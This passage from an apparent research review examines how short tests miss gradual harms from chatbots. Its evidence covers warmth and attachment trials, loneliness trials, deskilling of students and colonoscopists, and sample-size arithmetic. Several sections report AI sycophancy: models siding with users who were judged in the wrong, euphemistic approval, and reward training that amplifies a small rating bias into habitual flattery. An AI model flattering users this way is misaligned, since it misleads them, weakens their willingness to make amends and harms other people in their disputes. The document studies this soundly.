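Wanting, by contrast, increased over the weeks. Each Friday participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure of separation distress averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions. It also rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster the warmer the model. The fitted trend implies that by the fourth week the rise was about 3.7 points larger at the warmest setting than at the coldest. Over the same weeks, participants' sense that the model understood them declined, and faster with the warm versions.

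Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it partly reflects distress at the end of use and only partly an effect that built up over time. Differences by conversation topic show this buildup more clearly. People who discussed their emotional lives relied on the model more than those who discussed policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt disclosing personal things grew from 4 points to 9.

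Fading pleasure with growing attachment may not indicate a problem, since novelty also wears off in friendships and marriages while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but they see a difference because users also felt less understood over time, and a healthy relationship would normally deepen that feeling too. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on one question about sadness, and some sadness at the end of a pleasant routine is ordinary.

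The researchers fitted one trend line to each person's liking for the model and another to their wanting it. Both lines rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency.

This profile was more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones, with a number needed to harm of 23, or a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. For warm versions and emotional topics together, compared with cold versions and political topics, it was 11, or a difference of about 9 points. Combined with the reported odds ratios, these figures imply that roughly 25% of people showed the profile with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. For the combined comparison,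 they imply shares of about 27% and 18%.

"Harm" is a strong word for this profile, which depends only on the direction of two trends. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would fit it. So did nearly a fifth of those who discussed policy with a cold model. Ratings of the warm versions also started higher and then fell, so habituation alone would put more of their users in this group.

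Health measures showed no such split. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into an emotional and a social health score. Average scores for the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people ordinarily vary) on emotional health and 0.04 SD on social health, neither distinguishable from zero. The margins of error rule out average effects much larger than 0.1 SD over four weeks.

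Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people tended to find the model too much at λ = 1, the warmest setting. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Scores rose each year, and the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. Commercial chatbots were thus moving towards the level at which enjoyment and attachment peaked in the trial, although the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, a much smaller model than the best of that period.

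### Which results did the single session miss?

The table compares the single-session study with the month of use. Points are on scales of 0 to 100, "warm" means λ above 0, and "cold" means λ below 0.

| Outcome | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship, warm against cold | 1.3 points higher, not distinguishable from zero | 5.8 points higher |
| The same intention, emotional topics against policy | 2.7 points higher, not distinguishable from zero | 7.5 points higher |
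| Belief that AI systems really are conscious, warm against cold | 0.9 points higher, not distinguishable from zero | 4.9 points higher |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the model | No link with warmth | Most common with moderately warm versions |
| Emotional health, emotional topics against policy | No difference | 0.06 SD worse |
| Emotional and social health, warm against cold | No difference | No difference |

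To test participants' behaviour, researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month of use, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after one session.

People were randomly assigned to a version within each study, but not to one study or the other, so comparisons between the columns are weaker than comparisons within them. The four-week group also reported its intentions right after its last conversation, while the single-session group reported them a month after its only one. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect how recently people had talked to the model. Following up with the four-week group a month later would have helped separate the effect of recency from the effect of weeks of use.

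The small drop in emotional health among people who discussed their emotions is ambiguous in a similar way. Compared with the single-session group, people who talked about policy for a month improved slightly, while those who talked about their feelings stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the second group missed a benefit more than it was directly harmed.

### Three weeks of agreement

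That dial changed warmth and flattery together. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated agreement by giving versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone but different instructions on how to treat a user's views. A sycophantic version affirmed them, a neutral version presented several perspectives, and a challenging version raised counterarguments. Across five studies, 3,075 people took part.

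Even a single conversation had some effect. In a survey of 228 people about what they look for in advice, respondents wanted understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. Yet after one conversation about a personal problem, 391 other people rated the sycophantic version of the AI well above the neutral one on those kinds of support. Another 592 people had one such conversation and then imagined taking the same problem to someone close. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to have to work harder to be understood and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

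A trial with 1,364 Americans tested whether such expectations carry over into people's lives. Over three weeks, participants either had twelve conversations with one of the three versions or, in a control group, used none. The conversations covered topics where uncritical approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants who used the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts than those who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

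Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop to people comparing the chatbot with humans. The neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. A statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to lower satisfaction. The researchers also considered whether a flattering chatbot turns people against whoever they are in conflict with, but an additional study of 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation.

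Early in the three weeks, participants with the sycophantic version became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family, and this shift then held steady. But their feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing, even though it retained no memory of earlier conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that people who initially preferred humans for emotional support moved towards AI after a month of routine use of a general-purpose system. This change from a starting point is weaker evidence than a difference between randomised groups would be.

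The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure in advance, but as an exploratory one. They compared two chatbots, so the result doesn't show whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The trial also found no difference in people's intellectual humility or in how well understood they felt by other people.

In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabelled, for three exchanges each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Participants more often said that it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. Their choice was a first impression, and in the British trial first impressions overstated the appeal of warmth. The appeal of agreement may last longer, since throughout the three weeks the sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than the other groups did.

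### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Trials of loneliness disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from what each one compared the chatbot with.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the latest version of the paper, they report no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

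Although the trial was randomised, its link between heavier use and loneliness does not show that one caused the other. Researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Loneliness may have led to heavier use, or something else, such as a bad month at work, may have led to both. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign the amount of use. The trial also could not show whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, because every participant had one.

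In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) addressed that question with a much larger French trial. They asked some participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the first group, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial included 12,365 adults, half of them in the chatbot group, and that participants enjoyed the conversations. Fréget told the journalist that such conversations might sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

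This is strong evidence that adding a daily personal conversation with AI can do harm, at least to adults who would not otherwise have had one. It is weaker evidence about people who start such conversations because they want to. In a sample this large, even a very small change can be statistically significant. The AEA RCT Registry plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, specifies two surveys four weeks apart, so the data cannot show whether loneliness rose steadily or all at once.

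Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the reverse. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. People in that group also met more people in person, and their lead in daily social contacts widened over the two weeks, as one would expect if the effect accumulates. However, 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot.

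The same trial may also show a delayed effect. At the end of the fortnight the groups did not differ in how competent and autonomous people felt, but two weeks later the two-week group scored higher on both. It also remained less lonely, by 0.16 SD. Only 442 people answered that later survey, and more of the two-week group had finished the trial than of the control group (86% versus 74%). A reanalysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results for the end of the fortnight. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable.

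Other researchers have found that companions help. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, built a chatbot that gave caring replies, with typing delays and a memory of the last forty messages. People felt less lonely after talking to it, and in the journal version (2026) the researchers reported that it helped about as much as talking to another person. Daily use eased loneliness throughout a week, but the effect was temporary without longer engagement, according to a summary by Sasin, a business school in Bangkok. People could therefore feel less lonely after each session without any lasting change.

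In a longer trial, Lu and Guo randomly assigned 120 Chinese students with severe loneliness to either regular use of the companion app Replika or the usual campus support, such as counselling and wellbeing events. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. The students followed a detailed plan of activities, so that structure may explain part of the result. They also probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve. Even so, a five-month trial pointing towards benefit makes it hard to claim that companions generally isolate people.

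Two further trials found that chatbots did little to raise or lower loneliness. In one, 296 first-semester students texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. UBC News (2026) adds that the chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the other trial, which assigned 183 people to use an AI companion or play word games for 21 days and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health.

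These results could both be right if chatbots help people who have very little company but displace company for people who have some. Lu and Guo chose severely lonely students, whereas the French trial enrolled a broad sample of adults. But the trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including the product, the instructions and the alternative offered. The American trial of sycophancy also counts somewhat against this explanation, because its main effects were no stronger or weaker in people with limited social networks.

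### What happens when people stop?

Few researchers have directly measured distress when people stop using AI. The British participants grew sadder as their month ended, but two weeks without AI had no significant effect on the American ChatGPT users' emotional state. Most of the Americans used it for work, and they had agreed in advance to give it up for $40 a week. Anyone deeply attached to a chatbot would probably have declined that offer.

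Ordinary volunteers show little sign of compulsive use. Four weeks after the 21-day trial, word games were more habit-forming than the companion. After the student trial, participants who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the routine, ahead of chatbot users.

Choosing to stop using a companion also differs from losing it because a company has changed it or shut it down. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the consequences may vary with the nature and design of the disruption. An overnight shutdown, a change of personality and a planned farewell could therefore need separate tests. A trial in which everyone knows the end date covers only the planned farewell, the mildest of the three.

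### Small effects, paid volunteers and short trials

Where the trials found harm and reported its size, the average effect was small. Social satisfaction differed by a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale between the sycophantic and neutral groups, and loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) without AI. Few people would notice either change. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small averages can still matter across hundreds of millions of users, but this is true only if the effect is real and lasts. Zhao's team planned its sample to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so its estimate of 0.10 SD needs to be replicated.

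Most participants were also paid volunteers who followed a schedule. Before the British trial began, only 8% of its participants used AI for companionship or emotional support every week. People who seek out AI companions can be lonelier than their peers. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier studies of American students. Payment can hide harm by keeping the most attached people out of a trial, or create a false appearance of harm by making conversation a chore.

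Studies of people who choose these products run longer but lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of twelve months later. Heavy users at the start tended to turn to the chatbot more for companionship and disclose more to it later. Those who stayed heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, and less in-person time with other people statistically explained most of that link. The study measured current chatbot use, in-person time and final wellbeing all in the second survey, so it cannot show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by then.

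Folk and Dunn followed people at shorter intervals over a year. They found that loneliness preceded more social use of chatbots, and that such use preceded more loneliness, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. On a broader measure of social connection, they found that lower connection preceded more social use, but not the reverse. Another change in people's lives could still drive both, and the researchers urge caution.

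None of the randomised trials published in 2026 and described here kept people in their assigned conditions for more than four weeks, less than a fifth of the five months in the invented companion case. Researchers can't safely extrapolate the existing trends either. If the ratings in the British trial had continued in a straight line, the warm versions would have lost their whole engagement advantage by about the seventh week, while separation distress kept rising. But either trend could equally have levelled off in the fifth week.

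## Why can ratings and performance scores rise while users are being harmed?

A longer trial does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A proxy such as thumbs-up ratings reveals a harm only if the harm lowers it, and some harms leave the proxy unchanged or raise it. If the man with the companion chatbot fills out a nightly survey on whether its replies were polite and accurate, he can give the same answers in the fifth month as in the first. Meanwhile, his hours of use rise as he withdraws from his friends, and a company that measures success by hours of use will record an improvement.

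Two proxies matter most for harm from systems that work as designed. One is users' approval, which companies measure through ratings and continued use. The other is users' performance while they have the tool, such as the number of problems a student solves with a chatbot's help.

### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. That group's queries per user rose by more than 10% and its revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's top long-term goals were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a success.

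People who could not find an answer searched again, and the ads looked more useful beside bad results. To separate good growth from bad, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A search engine's query count can rise in a short test even when a bug has made the search worse. The company decides how many people get each version, so the total depends on sessions per user and queries per session, where a session is a run of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. More sessions per user usually means that satisfied people are coming back, but more queries per session can mean that users are struggling. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 lifts the total to 22. If the person later loses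 patience and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a short test will have ended by then.

A deliberate change can mislead testers in the same way as Bing's bug. The blogger glinden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customer happiness and revenue in the long term.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key measure for a search engine. The same measure would fail for a companion chatbot, because users can start more sessions as they become dependent on it. Before adopting any measure, testers therefore have to ask whether it would rise or fall if the product they are testing were harming people.

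### Flattering advice and the ratings it earns

Advice from an AI can mislead a user and still earn a high rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

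In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after criticism, in points on scales of 1 to 7.

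| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

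A company that collected only the data in the last two rows would choose the flattering version. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

Users did not recognise the flattery, so they did not mark it down. According to Stanford University (2026), the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. In one test, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

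The approving reply had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply changed people's judgements of the dispute. Making the adviser less friendly or labelling its replies as AI-written would therefore probably not prevent the effect.

The experiments have no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between flattering and critical replies, and the effect of a flattering chatbot compared with no chatbot could be much smaller. The live chats concerned ambiguous disputes, and no outside panel judged who had been at fault. Some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct, and the critical chatbot may have made others feel guilt they did not deserve. The experiments measured participants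 only right after a single exchange or conversation, so nobody knows whether fewer people went on to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how common such flattery is, and found that across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In an exchange quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in real life, since humans flatter too. Cheng and colleagues replied that judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results, and that no single human baseline fits, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once.

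Meng's objection concerns how much more AI flatters than humans do, so it does not apply to the experiments on users. The rates are dated because Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025.

### How training turns the error into a goal

A team that uses ratings to choose between two versions of a model may choose the worse one. Developers also train models on ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data before the April 2025 update, and training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a strong tendency in the model.

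In a common method, people compare two replies, A and B, and say which they prefer. A separate "reward model" learns to give every reply a score that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to an honest one 55 times in 100. The difference between the two replies' scores is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training moves the chatbot towards higher-scoring replies, while a setting called β (beta) limits how far it can drift from its starting point. In theory, the best possible result under these rules multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that flattered users half the time at the start would end up flattering them 88% of the time.

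Real training seldom reaches this theoretical optimum, and developers add other signals that can counteract flattery. Still, the example shows why a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for agreement, is worse than random errors in ratings, which tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to train on what happens to people later instead of on ratings. Outcomes such as regret or a repaired friendship appear days or weeks after a conversation, and companies rarely observe them. Even when they do, it is hard to tell which of many replies contributed. Ratings arrive immediately and each one applies to a particular reply, so companies train on ratings. Revenue and retention targets add to the problem by rewarding more conversation even when a user would be better off with less.

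### Practice scores and exam scores

A student who solves more problems with a chatbot's help may be learning more or leaving the work to the chatbot. The student's score while using it looks the same in both cases.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured performance and learning separately in a randomised trial at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

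One group of students practised with only a textbook and notes. Another also used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The last group used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers. Knowledge at Wharton explains that it guided students with hints instead of giving them answers. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the GPT Base group solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group solved 127% more. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

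Students who practiced with GPT Base did worse on the test than those who used a textbook, which Bastani and colleagues attribute to students using the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor did no harm, but students who used it did no better on the test despite very large gains in practice. Practice scores alone would therefore have made both chatbots look very successful, greatly overstating how much students learned even with the safer one.

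The trial was limited to one subject at one school and a model from 2023. Because its test followed practice, the trial cannot show whether the gap persisted for months. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in more than one way, so the trial does not show whether the hints or the teachers' input prevented the loss.

A later experiment in Turkey extends the question to teachers but does not repeat the original trial. FutureEd reports that Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, and colleagues followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in spring 2025. Their draft is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu suggests that teachers may have used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the material was not good enough.

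### Detection rates on days without AI

Unlike students, who are still learning a skill, experienced doctors already have one they could lose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

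*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others. The study compared roughly three months before the tool's introduction with three months after.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
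|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would see a benefit of 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the doctors had AI, although chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit for this reason. If doctors in those trials used AI on some patients and not on others, using it could have worsened their performance without it, which served as the comparison.

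Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the whole fall, one more patient had a missed adenoma for about every 17 unassisted examinations (the number needed to harm). Given the margin of error, that number could be from about 10 to 63.

But AI may not have caused all of the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

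The detailed results give further reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. It fell by 2.9 points among the fourteen male doctors, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and by 15.1 points among the five women, so a few individuals account for much of the total fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

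*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, found no lasting loss in polyp detection after the doctors stopped using AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. Among six experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group's final rate was not distinguishable from its starting rate.

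Both studies may be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool, since it did not improve their detection.

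The Norwegian study was not randomised either. The less experienced doctors had many months of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. The study's margins of error still exclude a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. It also used a different measure of detection from the Polish study.

Other evidence on doctors is thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but it covered only six people and used existing records. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

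Detection is itself a proxy for preventing cancer. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), many of the extra growths found with AI are very small adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### Testing people without the tool

The Turkish and Polish researchers found losses because they tested people with the AI switched off. A thorough test would first measure what people can do alone. Researchers would then give the tool to a randomly chosen half and later test everyone without it. At least one unaided test should take place while people still use the tool at other times, to detect reliance that might fade once they stop, as the loss in the Polish study might have. Another should take place some weeks after they stop, to detect a lasting loss of skill.

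None of the studies above did all of this. The Turkish trial assigned groups at random but used only one kind of follow-up test, and neither colonoscopy study had a group of doctors who never used AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without, in random order. The gap between periods would need to be long enough, or the AI's effect could carry over into the period without it.

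An unaided test also cannot show how people perform when they have the tool and it is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried they should be about ten past intensive-care patients. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

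An average can hide the cases where AI predictions make performance worse. If nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and one in ten worsened it by 108%, performance would still improve by about 43% on average. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

Testers can apply the equivalent of an unaided test to advice by examining a person's judgement after the conversation. Cheng and colleagues did this by asking about apologies, and a tester could also ask participants to state the other side's case. Testers would learn more about the effect of the advice from either measure than from asking people whether they liked it.

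### When is the loss a harm?

People may have good reasons to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort, and it is not obvious that a company should overrule an adult's choice. Anderson and colleagues accept this. They want chatbots to offer an opt-in mode that serves long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether the chatbot just carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and could overrule any objection it raised.

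That reply is strongest when people know what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described flattering chatbots as "objective" and "fair", so their high ratings do not show that they wanted flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers revealed the set-up only after participants had given their ratings. Asking for a second rating then would have shown how many still preferred the flattering version. A user's consent also does not cover the other person in a quarrel, who may never get an apology and cannot rate the chatbot's response.

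Another reply is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Few drivers miss being able to navigate with a paper map. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, sums up this side of the colonoscopy debate in the Science Media Centre's article as "who cares if more cancer is identified". But Tucker also warns that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if the doctors supervising it put in less effort.

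The argument works only if people perform at least as well with the tool as they did before, and can count on having it. In Poland, the doctors' rate with AI was no better than their earlier rate without it. The Turkish students had to take their test without the tool, and later mathematics builds on what they were supposed to learn. People may also need the old skill to notice when the tool is wrong, even if the AI does most of the work.

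Better design can prevent the loss, as it did with GPT Tutor. An earlier study of 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), found that people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received none. These results are evidence against the claim that AI help inevitably weakens learning. Unaided tests are still needed, because practice scores rose with both GPT Base and GPT Tutor, and only the test without AI showed that GPT Base was harming students. A safer design also protects only the students who use it, and a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

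## How large and how long must a test be to detect a gradual harm?

A test that measures the right outcome can still miss a harm if it has too few participants or ends too soon. Testers can work out in advance how large and long a test must be. This depends on how common the harm is, how often the same problem occurs among people who don't use the product, and how long the harm takes to appear.

### Finding a rare pattern

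Suppose testers are looking for a pattern that occurs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That is the share of Claude.ai conversations in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. If the testers pick conversations at random:

chance that the sample contains no case = (1 − p)^n

Let p be the share of conversations with the pattern (0.00076) and n the number of conversations in the sample. Each conversation has a 1 − p chance of being free of the pattern, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n. A test of 1,000 conversations therefore has a chance of 0.99924^1,000, or about 47%, of containing no cases. Testers need about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

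A sample can contain a case that testers fail to recognise. Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. If testers recognise 90% of cases, they need about 4,400 conversations for a 95% chance of spotting one, and if they recognise half, about 7,900. If they recognise none, a larger sample doesn't help. A reviewer who reads the companion chatbot's replies one evening at a time will recognise none, because every reply is acceptable.

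The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can prove. If a test of n people or conversations finds no cases, the highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula. For samples above about 30, the result is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean test of 1,000 conversations is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, about four times the rate in the example. This limit is reliable only if the test conversations resemble real use and the testers would have noticed a case.

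### Detecting a rise above a background rate

Most gradual harms also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US medicines regulator, treats a few well-documented cases of severe liver injury as a warning sign even without a control group, because such injuries almost never occur spontaneously. The guidance contrasts these with sudden deaths among heart patients, which are common enough that only a comparison can reveal an increase. Loneliness and lost sleep are far more common still, so detecting an increase in them also requires a comparison group.

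Suppose 1.0 in every 1,000 people has a mental health crisis that leads to a hospital admission each year, and a chatbot raises the rate among its users to 1.2. The number needed to harm is 5,000, so among 100 million users the chatbot would cause 20,000 extra admissions a year. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

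The rate without the chatbot is p₁ (0.001) and the rate with it is p₂ (0.0012). The terms in square brackets measure the variation due to chance. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a harmless chatbot would trigger a false alarm in one trial out of twenty. The number 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

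The trial would need about 430,000 people in each group, followed for a year. It would then expect about 431 hospital admissions in one group and 517 in the other. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 31, so a true difference of 86 would usually be detectable. A company with hundreds of millions of users could assign that many people to two versions of a product, but finding out which of them went to hospital would be much harder.

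Few online experiments last a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms run from three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most experiments last two weeks or less. If admissions are spread evenly over the year, a two-week test captures one twenty-sixth of them, so the trial needs about 11 million people in each group.

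### When the harm starts after the test ends

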